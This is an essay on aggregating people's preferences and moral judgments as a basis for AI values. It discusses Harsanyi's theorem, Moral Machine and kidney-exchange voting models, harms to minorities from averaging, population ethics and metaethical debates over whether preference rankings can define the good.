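Unanimity requires society to be indifferent whenever everyone is, so social value can depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and it must also give society the average of the two social values. Most formulas don't meet this requirement. Suppose a formula squares a person's utility, and the two outcomes give them utilities of 0 and 2. The toss has a utility of 1 for them, so the formula gives it a social value of 1² = 1, but the average of 0² and 2² is 2. Only a weighted sum of utilities, perhaps with a constant added, always meets the requirement.

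The theorem does not tell us the weights, and neither do people's choices. Take two people and two options:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second person, on a doubled scale | 0 | 1.2 |
| New sum | 1 | 1.2 |

The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling the second person's numbers changes none of their preferences, even between gambles. But the doubling changes which option has the higher total, from X to Y. We could not use even a perfect predictive model to decide which scale is right, because both scales predict exactly the same choices.

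Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone choosing for society with an equal chance of being any of its members. But equal weights mean nothing until we put everyone's preferences on a common scale. We could set each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, which would make X and Y tie, but then someone who barely cared about the result would count as much as someone whose life depended on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that we can sometimes compare different people's preferences. For example, one person's wish to avoid a severe illness should plainly count for more than another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask. But they argue that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory alone cannot provide.

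Harsanyi's assumptions are also open to doubt. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption about how society ranks gambles. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a weighted sum with equal weights ranks tossing a coin no higher than giving the kidney to one of them, though many people would think the toss fairer. The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities. Suppose a blood test will determine whether patient A or patient B gets the kidney, and you want A to get it while I want B to. We might both welcome the test because you are confident that A will pass and I am confident that B will. Our agreement would rest on contradictory beliefs, so it would be a weak reason for society to welcome the test.

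### Are moral judgments like interests?

Harsanyi's theorem is easier to accept for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life, than for moral preferences. If patient A gets the kidney, A gains ten years of life, while a stranger who judges that A should get it gains at most some satisfaction. If we added strangers' judgments to A's interest, a patient whose story had moved thousands of people would get the kidney over an equally needy patient nobody had heard of. Strangers who judged impartially have also already weighed both patients' interests, so adding up their judgments would count those interests again for every stranger. We could exclude all preferences about other people's lives, but that would exclude most moral preferences.

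A better reason to combine moral judgments is that many judges may be more reliable than one. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that one person's idiosyncratic moral mistakes may cancel out when many people's judgments are combined. Condorcet worked out the mathematics. If a case has a right answer and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Combining judgments does not remove mistakes that most people share, and people who grew up in the same society are likely to share some. The argument also treats votes as evidence of an answer that does not depend on them, so it does not support the idea that the vote makes an answer right.

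Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that giving everyone's moral judgments equal weight is often wrong. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers do not notice insults aimed at a small group, averaging their ratings will produce a chatbot that harms that group. One could instead choose raters from the people most affected, who may understand the harm better, or put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. These policies may be sensible, but each needs a moral argument, which we cannot get from the ratings themselves.

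### Voting models for cars, kidneys and food

Several research groups have built working systems despite these difficulties. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website. They fitted a separate choice model to each person, with weights for 23 features such as the types of character and whether they were crossing legally, and then averaged the weights across everyone. For a new dilemma, the system uses the averaged weights to calculate a value for each outcome and picks the one with the highest value.

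Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if we describe a population by a single model of this kind, the common voting rules all accept the outcome with the highest average value. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) found that many well-known rules also behave well when researchers learn the voters' preferences in other ways. Averaging removes the disagreement by replacing 1.3 million different people with copies of one average voter whose choices vary at random. Such voters never produce Condorcet's circle. The system therefore gives up Arrow's first condition, so these results are consistent with his theorem.

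To test the averaging, the researchers compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with those of a Borda count among voters sampled from the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But the votes were simulated, so nobody knows how the real people would have voted, and the test didn't measure whether the choices were right. The individual models were probably rough, because each person had answered only about 14 dilemmas. In a simulation with simpler dilemmas, even 30 answers per voter identified the right winner only 84.3% of the time.

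Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave public opinion a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients who are medically incompatible with their willing donors trade donors with each other. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, and two others have type B and donors with type A. Only one of those two can trade with the first patient. Standard software picks one arbitrarily, but Freedman and colleagues wanted to use people's moral judgments to choose.

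They first asked 100 people which features of patients should count, and kept the three most common kinds of answer: age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Only 18 people mentioned dependants, so the researchers left them out. The 289 people whose kidney choices other researchers later compared with those of language models then chose between eight types of patient. Freedman and colleagues gave each type a score, *p*, such that the probability of a randomly chosen person favouring type *i* over type *j* was

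P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

A young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, and a similar patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of people (1/1.236) would choose the first. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that scores like these measure how often people prefer one patient, not how much more they think saving that patient matters. A score about four times as high therefore doesn't mean that the first patient's life is four times as valuable. If everyone thought the first patient's claim was only very slightly stronger, the ratio between the scores would be enormous.

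Freedman and colleagues recognised the problem. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between equally large sets, because nobody in the survey had compared saving one patient with saving two. In 20 simulations of five years of exchanges, the standard software matched about 62% of patients of every type, while the new version matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Patients with hard-to-match blood types accounted for most of the difference. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order changed very little, so the results depended almost entirely on the ranking. The researchers did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, which they thought would need advice from doctors, patients and donors.

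In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a system for allocating food donations that they developed with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that delivers donated food to organisations such as food pantries. They consulted the people involved. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. For each donation, the system combined the models' rankings with a Borda count. These voters knew far more about their subject than most visitors to the Moral Machine. But somebody still had to decide who counted as a stakeholder, which is harder when the subject is the good in general.

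### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that averaging gives minorities less than their share, even though it looks like a compromise. Their model has two groups, and the members of each group agree with one another. Suppose 70% of people think only years of life matter and 30% think only waiting time matters. The averaged weights are then 0.7 for years of life and 0.3 for waiting time.

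The groups disagree whenever one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer. The minority wins only if the second patient's lead in waiting is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the first patient's lead in years, measured on comparable scales. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the minority wins about 26% of disputes, a little less than its 30% share of the population. It does worse as the groups' views move further apart. If it held the opposite view from the majority, giving years a weight of −1, the average weight on years would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is still positive, so the minority would lose every dispute.

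The majority can also gain by lying. If it claims that a long wait counts against a patient, with a weight of −0.43, the average weight on waiting is

0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0,

and the minority's view disappears. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence like this, whatever the minority reports. If the two groups reach a point where neither could do better by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are almost opposed and close in size, there may be no such point. None of this would matter if we really knew everyone's true preferences. But a project that had to learn them by asking would be vulnerable, especially once people knew that their answers would help to define the good.

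Other rules also have drawbacks. Taking a majority vote on each case, or the median weight on each feature, would give the minority in this example nothing. Picking one person at random and following their preferences would give the minority its way 30% of the time, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance. The rule would also be a strange definition of the good, since whether A ought to get the kidney would depend on a random draw.

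It is also unclear whether a minority should win disputes in proportion to its size. That seems fair when people are sharing power or resources. But if 30% of people were prejudiced against patients of B's religion, few of us would want that prejudice to decide 30% of the disputes. We have to look at people's reasons to distinguish this minority from the one that cares about waiting time.

### Combining values instead of verdicts

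Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed moral graph elicitation, a method of asking people for their reasons. They tried it with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant thought about how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. An interviewer program based on GPT-4 asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the program asked about choices they had made or people they admired. The program then summarised each participant's answers on a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl make her own decision, and another about helping her find people with more experience of life.

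Participants then read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values.

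Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Women who had considered an abortion mentioned "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose in the ranking as more people's judgments came in, although it fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance.

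This is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but it concerns how a chatbot should talk to the girl, and people can agree about that while disagreeing about whether abortion is wrong. GPT-4 may also have influenced the judgments, because it wrote the stories to make each change of values look plausible. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some conflicts may have no value that both sides consider wiser. They hope that information about how values fit together will help to avoid results like Arrow's. But majority judgments about which values are wiser can form a cycle, just as votes can. The graph contained one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they ranked the values.

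In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for more methods of this kind, which they describe as "thick models of value". They object that a preference ordering mixes people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and leaves out why anyone holds the preference. If a society stops accepting slavery, a model of its preferences records only the change, while a thick model would also represent why it was an improvement.

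Edelman and colleagues describe several ways to decide what belongs in such a model. One could accept only considerations that people see as part of living well, and not just as means to something else. One could also require a value to connect with how people actually live and justify their actions, to prove useful across many situations, or, if it is new, to improve on an old value, for example by correcting an oversight. They compare these limits to a grammar, which restricts how people can speak without telling them what to say. The comparison makes the limits sound a little more neutral than they are, since deciding what counts as an improvement already takes a position on some moral questions. They also acknowledge that the work is mostly theoretical and that few systems use it.

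### Standards that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the search for a single ranking. They propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate standards for its particular job, as societies already do with laws and professional rules. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming anyone else. In the kidney case, doctors, donors and patients would look for an allocation policy they could all accept, even if for different reasons.

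The proposal has practical advantages. People can often agree on a rule without agreeing on how to value every possible outcome. They also don't have to trust one powerful organisation to weigh the preferences of all humanity, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think no AI developer would have an incentive to do impartially. If negotiation is impossible or too slow, they suggest using the standards people would have agreed on. Different groups could use different systems where those systems have little effect on outsiders.

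However, an agreement may only reflect who had more power. A patient who will die without a transplant may accept very bad terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want standards that no one could reasonably reject, or an agreement that starts from a fair bargaining position. "Fair" and "reasonably" are moral terms, so the procedure depends on ethical judgments made beforehand. This doesn't count against the procedure as a way of living together, and its supporters see avoiding any universal account of which outcomes are better as an advantage. But the procedure replaces a formal definition of the good rather than providing one.

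### Those who cannot answer

All these methods begin with people who can answer questions or negotiate. Children also need kidneys, but the youngest person in Freedman and colleagues' surveys was 19. Older children could answer some of the questions, but infants could not. Many animals can suffer, but as far as we know they make no judgments about how scarce organs should be shared or whom a car should hit. The Moral Machine recorded only human preferences, and its visitors strongly preferred saving humans to saving pets.

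The effect of leaving out infants and animals depends on what we are combining. If we add up everyone's interests, as Bentham did, theirs count directly, though we have to estimate them. If we combine moral preferences, infants and animals count only as much as the respondents think they should. We could appoint someone to answer on behalf of a cow, but we would have to decide what is good for a cow and how much weight to give the answers. A vote would not settle this, because we would first have to decide who could vote.

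Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect how many of them there will be and who they are. Eckersley notes that learning values by pooling the preferences of existing people may already commit us to the disputed philosophical view that effects on particular people take priority over creating new people. At worst, it could amount to what Eckersley calls "dictatorship of the present".

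### Populations of different sizes

Even if we knew how well off everyone would be, including people who don't yet exist, we might be unable to rank the possible futures without contradicting some strong moral convictions. Eckersley bases this argument on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In one of the simplest, we compare four populations. The numbers here are only illustrative, and any welfare above zero means a life worth living:

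1. One million people with a welfare of 100.
2. The same million people with a welfare of 101, plus one billion people with a welfare of 1.
3. 1.001 billion people with a welfare of 2.
4. 1.001 billion people with a welfare of 3.

The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second, because although a million people fall from 101 to 2, a billion people gain, the total rises and a huge inequality disappears. The fourth is better than the third because everyone is better off. So the fourth should be better than the first. But many people are convinced that a population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. These judgments form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking is consistent with all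 of them.

Each familiar formula rejects one of the judgments. Adding up welfare puts the fourth population above the first, a ranking the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "Repugnant Conclusion". Averaging welfare makes the second population much worse than the first, even though everyone in the first would be better off in the second and all the added people have lives worth living. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these answers into a powerful system while people disagree so much about them.

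Learning the answer from people's choices would not help, because the same people may find every step of the circle convincing. A model could predict each of their judgments perfectly and still not produce a consistent ranking. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an exact objective function, a formula that ranks every outcome. These systems could use a partial ordering, which can leave some outcomes unranked, as a person might with patients A and B, or they could assign probabilities to different rankings.

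Eckersley also proved that we would have to leave at least two of the comparisons in such a circle open. If we accept that the second population is at least as good as the first, the third at least as good as the second, and the fourth better than the third, transitivity puts the fourth above the first, so we can't leave only that last comparison open. With two or more comparisons open, someone who had to choose between those populations would need another way to decide. Eckersley suggests looking for a clearly better option, asking a human supervisor, choosing at random or doing nothing, but admits that none of these is ideal.

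## Whether what people would prefer is what is good

Suppose people agreed on whose preferences to count, how to correct them and how to combine them into a single ranking, and a model predicted that ranking perfectly. The ranking puts giving the kidney to patient A above giving it to patient B. If it defines the good, A ought to get the kidney. If it only describes what people would conclude, they could still be wrong about who ought to get it.

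### Moore's open question

Moore thought that every definition of this kind must fail. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he tests the idea that the good is what "we desire to desire", a view close to the theory of value David Lewis later defended. Moore points out that if we desire to desire a fair waiting list, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire one. We understand this question without taking it to mean "do we desire to desire to desire to desire a fair waiting list?" He concludes that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are different notions.

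The same test seems to count against the ranking as a definition of "good". We can sensibly ask "Everyone would favour A after full correction, but should A get the kidney?", but not "He is an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire might be good, but that would be a substantial claim about which things are good, and we could not establish it by defining a word.

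The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reviews a century of objections and finds no consensus. One objection is that a correct analysis can be surprising, because people often use a concept without fully knowing what it contains. Moore's defenders reply that a correct analysis eventually seems obvious, and that no amount of reflection makes "pleasure is good" sound like an explanation of a word. This reply is less effective against the ranking, because nobody has seen the finished ranking or had time to get used to it.

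### Water and H2O

A more influential reply, from the 1970s onwards, accepts that the two notions differ but holds that being good and being high in the ranking may still be one property, even though nobody could discover this by thinking about the words. "Water" and "H2O" do not mean the same thing, and it took experiments to show that water is H2O, yet being water and being H2O are one property.

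Derek Parfit answered that the word "water" leaves a gap for chemists to fill. The word refers to whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and this turned out to be H2O. He thought "good" has no such gap, because it does not refer to whatever plays a certain role.

Defenders of the comparison also have to explain how "good" came to refer to one property rather than another. Richard Boyd answers that a word refers to the property that regulates how people use it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to show that this account gives the wrong result for moral words.

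Horgan and Timmons adapted Moral Twin Earth from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet like ours where the liquid in the lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water", but most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" much as we do, to evaluate acts and decide what to do. But in the thought experiment, our use of the word follows whatever produces the most happiness, while theirs follows whatever they could will everyone to do. If someone here calls it good to kill an innocent person to save many, and someone there calls it "not good", Boyd's theory seems to imply that both may be right, because they are describing different properties. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously disagree.

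Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that critics overlook a condition in Boyd's theory. A word refers to a property only if people's use of it tends to bring their beliefs closer to the truth about that property. Suppose both communities keep reasoning without bias. If they converge, they were probably talking about the same property, and their disagreement was real. Boyd interprets past disputes over slavery this way and attributes the earlier views to self-interest and other distortions. If the communities never converge, at least one of them must use "good" for a different purpose, have started with too many false beliefs, or reason unreliably about goodness. Väyrynen argues that in any of these cases it is no longer clear that both are talking about the same property.

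Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that our intuitions about what words mean on Moral Twin Earth should not count as evidence. Speaking English makes us good judges of English sentences, but the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth speak another language. This is a fair point about words, but two people who would never converge can still clash over whether to kill someone, whatever their words refer to.

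A successful defence of Boyd's theory would do little to show that the ranking defines what is good. In his theory, people gradually discover what is good. Their agreement would be evidence that they had discovered it, but would not make it good, much as chemists' agreement is evidence that water is H2O but does not make it so.

### Jackson's moral functionalism

Frank Jackson's moral functionalism is the closest that philosophers have come to defining the good from what people believe about it. Jackson denies Parfit's claim that "good" has no gap to fill. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, start from "folk morality", the network of beliefs that people rely on when they use moral words. It has three kinds of clause:

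- Input clauses lead from ordinary facts to moral verdicts. For example, killing is typically wrong.
- Internal role clauses connect moral ideas with each other. For example, doing what is best is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

The models of kidney and self-driving car decisions are, in effect, attempts to write the input clauses. Jackson's definition uses "mature folk morality", the theory people would eventually converge on, because current folk morality contains contradictions and attitudes we should give up.

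To turn this theory into a definition, Jackson uses a technique from Frank Ramsey, whose lotteries for measuring utility came up earlier. Suppose mature folk morality consisted of only two sentences:

1. Saving a life is good.
2. An act is right exactly when no alternative would do more good.

We replace "good" with *x* and "right" with *y*, and say that something fits:

There are properties *x* and *y* such that saving a life has *x*, and an act has *y* exactly when no alternative would produce more of what has *x*.

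This sentence contains no moral words. If we write T(*x*, *y*) for everything after "such that", the definition is

*o* is good if and only if, for some *x* and *y*, *o* has *x* and T(*x*, *y*).

"Good" therefore names whatever property fills its place in the theory. In the toy theory, that could be adding years to someone's life. The right act would then be to give the kidney to B, who would gain 20 years, rather than to A, who would gain 10. But preventing a death also fits, and by that standard giving the kidney to either patient is right.

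Williamson makes this objection to the full theory in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* (2001). Jackson's definition assumes that exactly one set of properties fits folk morality, but if folk morality is loose enough that some set is sure to fit, several may. We can rule out some of them by adding sentences to folk morality, such as "it is better to give someone 20 more years than 10", but if we add too many, there may be no set that fits them all.

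Elliott and Isserow explain in *Moral Kombat* that "good" names whatever comes closest to fitting folk morality, provided it comes close enough. Some parts of folk morality may therefore be false, even though folk morality gives moral words their meaning. If "good" just meant "high in the combined ranking", the ranking could never be wrong about what is good.

Jackson and Pettit's main argument for the theory comes from how philosophers debate. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that we should always produce the greatest total well-being, object that it would sometimes have us punish the innocent or that it demands too much. Suppose utilitarians answered every such objection, and after careful thought everyone accepted their verdicts. Jackson and Pettit suggest that no one could ask for more. We should expect this if folk morality gives moral words their meaning, because the utilitarians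 would have shown that their theory fits folk morality.

That is a good argument about when to stop arguing, but a realist can say that a debate that ends this way might still have reached the wrong answer. Jackson and Pettit also use a moral word when they say that mature folk morality leaves out attitudes that we "rightly" see we must abandon. Unless this just means the attitudes people would in fact abandon, the definition is circular in the same way as an idealisation designed to remove a doctor's religious prejudice.

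Jackson argues separately that every moral property can be described in non-moral terms. Nearly everyone accepts that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So for every moral word, there should be some non-moral description, perhaps an enormously long one, that applies to exactly the same things in every possible case. Jackson concludes that the word and the description name the same property. But it is doubtful that two properties must be identical just because they always occur together. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, yet having three sides seems different from having three angles. *Non-Naturalism* argues that Jackson's argument risks assuming its own conclusion unless its defenders justify a controversial view about what properties are. If properties that always occur together can still be different, a ranking could match goodness in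 every possible case and still not be what goodness is.

### If people do not converge

Jackson and Pettit hope that people will converge, and point out that philosophers who publish arguments about ethics presumably hope so too. But they accept that there may be several mature moralities, each consistent and largely similar to the others. Moral words would then mean slightly different things to different groups, and some moral disputes would be merely verbal.

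Suppose half of humanity ends up counting patients' dependants when allocating kidneys and the other half ends up ignoring them. "A should get the kidney" could be true in the first group's sense of "should" and false in the second's. We would then have two formal definitions of the good and no better reason to accept one than the other. Horgan and Timmons used Moral Twin Earth against Jackson's theory for this reason in 2009. Freiman notes in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that the case also threatens theories that define value by what people are disposed to value, which include several accounts of idealised preference.

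Elliott and Isserow reply that whether people disagree depends on what they believe, so they can disagree even when their sentences don't contradict each other. They imagine Sonya, who says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, a visitor from another world, who says it is not. Even if both sentences are true in the speakers' own languages, Sonya and Kano really disagree, because she thinks there are usually weighty, unselfish reasons to give to charity and he thinks there aren't. If Kano had instead said it was fine to "torture" puppies, but the word meant "play with" in his language, he would not be disagreeing with someone who thinks torturing puppies is wrong.

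The reply is convincing as long as Sonya and Kano mean the same thing by "reason". If each community's moral theory also determines what counts as a weighty reason, the same problem arises for "reason".

### What each view of ethics would accept

Moral realists, in the sense relevant here, believe that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks. For them, the ranking is at most evidence of what is good, just as doctors' opinions are evidence of what is wrong with a patient. The best argument for this view is that when people reflect on a moral question, they seem to be trying to get something right, and the idea that everyone is wrong about it makes sense. Realists could still take the ranking very seriously, especially if people had reached the same conclusions independently.

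Constructivists believe that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's moral attitudes. Response-dependence theorists compare goodness to colour. On one common view, to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light, and goodness might similarly be whatever people would favour under the right conditions. Both groups could accept the ranking as a definition of goodness if they approved of how we had produced it. Both can explain how people know about goodness and why they care about it, which is harder for someone who thinks goodness has nothing to do with our attitudes.

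Expressivists hold that calling something good expresses an attitude towards it, such as approval or a commitment to pursue it, rather than describing it. This would explain why Moore's question stays open. We can know what people would prefer without favouring it ourselves, so knowing it doesn't settle whether to call it good. An expressivist can still say "the good is whatever humanity would prefer", but would be expressing a commitment to follow those preferences, and others could argue against that commitment on moral grounds.

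Relativists believe that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society. They would expect many definitions of the good, and can explain why informed people continue to disagree without supposing that some of them fail to see the facts. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) recommends a similar shift in how researchers talk about software, from asking whether a system is ethical to asking what values it has and whose they are. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no set of test cases, including the Moral Machine's, can measure whether a system is ethical, and that researchers who think otherwise are assuming moral realism without defending it. But it can be hard for a relativist to say whose values they are, because a surgeon, for example, may belong to a country, a religion and a profession with three different views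 about who should get a kidney.

### A society that would keep slavery

The members of a society might endorse slavery even after ideal reflection. They could know how much enslaved people suffer, reason consistently and have imagined living in slavery themselves, but still care more about preserving their social order. If the good is what people would prefer on reflection, slavery seems to be good in that society. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, insists that whether something satisfies a preference is a different question from whether it is good, and that evil preferences should count for nothing "even if everyone shares them".

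A defender of the definition might reply that no such society could exist, because real slaveholders relied on falsehoods about the people they enslaved and on self-serving excuses. That may well be true of the slaveholders we know about, but nobody has shown that every consistent and informed set of values rules out slavery. And if the definition gives the right answer only because people happen to be decent, it does not explain what is wrong with slavery.

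Another reply is that the enslaved people's preferences must count too. This makes an endorsement of slavery much less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. If 10% of the population is enslaved, the other 90% can outvote them under majority rule. Some enslaved people might also have learned to accept their position. Most of us would think it fair to give enslaved people a veto, but we would be choosing that rule because we already believe slavery is wrong.

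A third option is to define "good" by the preferences that we, as we actually are, would have on reflection. Slavery would then be bad everywhere, including in societies that endorse it. But philosophers in those societies could define "good" by their own preferences in the same way, and we would need some further reason to prefer our definition. We might also turn out to be a society that would endorse slavery on reflection. Lewis considered this kind of definition and thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it.

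If a whole society approves of slavery, realists can say that it is mistaken. Expressivists can condemn it just as firmly, because people who oppose slavery usually oppose it even in situations where everyone, including themselves, would approve of it. A relativist has to say that slavery is wrong by our standards but not by theirs. Sharon Street, a leading constructivist, accepts a similar result for an imaginary Caligula whose values consistently favour torture. She thinks he makes no mistake about his reasons, although the rest of us have every reason to stop him. Many people will find that hard to accept, but it follows from the view that values have no source outside the people who hold them.

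### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about the ranking. Would people prefer to give the kidney to A because that is good, or is it good because they would prefer it?

Suppose people would prefer to give A the kidney because doing so is good. Then their preference is a response to something about the patients, and it is evidence of what is good, as smoke is evidence of fire. We could use the preference to find out what is good in practice, but A's needs would explain why A should get the kidney.

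If something is good because people would prefer it, different preferences would have made something else good. This can sound odd. Väyrynen contrasts the plausible claim that "kicking dogs wouldn't be bad if it didn't cause pain and suffering" with the implausible claim that "kicking dogs wouldn't be bad if we approved of it". The idealised judges would also be in a strange position. Christiano's simulated philosopher, who spends millions of years working out what is good, could not make any progress by learning that the good is whatever the philosopher eventually answers. The philosopher would still have to think about suffering, fairness and so on, as if there were something to get right.

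Response-dependence theorists can reasonably reply that we look at a tomato, not at ourselves, to decide whether it is red, yet redness may still depend on how things look to people. In the same way, judges should attend to the patients' needs, and those needs may be reasons only because people are disposed to respond to them. This explains why the judges don't need to examine their own responses, but it doesn't make it any more plausible that approving of cruelty to dogs would make it harmless to the dogs or acceptable to us. The defender therefore again has to tie the definition to our actual responses.

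### Evolutionary debunking

Treating preferences as evidence avoids these problems but raises the question of whether they are good evidence. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the worry with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats evolution as the pill:

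1. Natural selection strongly influenced our values.
2. Natural selection favours whatever helps us reproduce, whether or not it is morally true.
3. So our values are unjustified.

If this argument works against all our values, correcting them won't help, because we would have to use other evolved values to decide what counts as an improvement. Even a model that predicted people's moral judgments perfectly would then be predicting judgments that are an unreliable guide to what is good.

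Street uses an evolutionary debunking argument in favour of constructivism. Dale and Saad compare morality to etiquette. Showing that history produced our attitudes about etiquette would not debunk its rules, because those attitudes make the rules correct. If moral facts also depend on our attitudes, evolution could have given us different moral facts but not mistaken beliefs about all of them. Constructivists can therefore answer the debunking argument, but their answer relies on the same dependence on attitudes that made the slavery test so difficult. Realists can say that the slave society is wrong, but they must explain how we came to know this.

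One realist explanation, which David Enoch has defended, is that survival is at least somewhat good, so evolution would have pushed us towards roughly correct values without aiming at them. This explanation assumes a value to defend our values, but demanding a defence that assumes none may be unreasonable, since nobody could defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on what they had seen. Dale and Saad consider arguments against all our values less plausible than arguments against particular ones. For example, some philosophers argue that evolution explains away our partiality to our own species or our wish to see wrongdoers suffer. If we accept such an argument against a preference, we should give that preference less weight as evidence, however many people share it.

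### Harris's science of well-being

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), Sam Harris argues that questions about values are questions about the well-being of conscious creatures, and that scientists can study what increases it. His science of morality does not start with people's moral opinions, which can be wrong, just as their opinions about medicine can be. On his view, the slave society is wrong because slavery ruins lives, even if everyone there approves.

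Harris asks us to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. If anything is bad, that universe is, and any change to it would be an improvement. Harris also compares well-being to health, which has no exact definition. Nobody thinks doctors must prove that health is worth having before they can study it.

The physicist Sean Carroll has objected that there is no single definition of well-being, no simple way of adding it up across people, and no proof that we should maximise it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has asked how Harris knows that right acts are those that increase well-being, and whether we should care about the total or the average. Harris's thought experiment shows at most that well-being matters, not that it is all that matters. Someone who thinks that A has earned the kidney by waiting can still agree that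 universal agony would be terrible.

The comparison with health works because doctors and patients usually want the same thing. But sometimes they disagree, as when a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Medical science can predict what will happen then, but it can't determine whether the patient's life should come before their faith. Harris's definition therefore needs moral support from somewhere else. In practice, much of that support comes from our agreement with his examples, which is itself a moral judgment.

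A defender can answer that this is too strict a standard for a definition. The philosopher Patricia Churchland points out that Hume's warning about "is" and "ought" concerns deduction, and that people rarely solve practical problems by deduction alone. They weigh what they know about people's needs and settle on the best solution they can find. Facts about well-being are therefore highly relevant to ethics, but that doesn't make them a definition of the good.

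### Models as evidence and as a basis for decisions

Predictive models of moral judgment can play a similar part in moral inquiry. Greene (2010) gives an example in *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*. About 30% of people approved of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five, while about 60% approved of using a switch to drop the person through a trapdoor. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the killer uses physical force. Greene says that if someone called from the footbridge for advice, we would never reply that it depends on whether they plan to use their hands or a switch.

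The experiment shows what influences people, and the imaginary phone call gives them a reason to discount it. Whether to discount it is a moral judgment, and people may disagree. Someone could accept that hands and switches are equivalent and conclude that the trapdoor is as wrong as the push. Even so, they have learned from the experiment that their judgments respond to something they don't think matters. A model trained on millions of decisions could find many such influences. One such model showed that people give large pedestrians less benefit of the doubt.

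Greene suggests more generally that quick intuitions are reliable where evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them, and less so on new problems such as climate change, which call for slower reasoning. He compares these intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they were designed for. If that is right, a model of people's intuitions is better evidence about keeping promises to friends than about the distant future. But a culture can also train people to feel comfortable with slavery, so we need an independent way to tell when training has made an intuition reliable.

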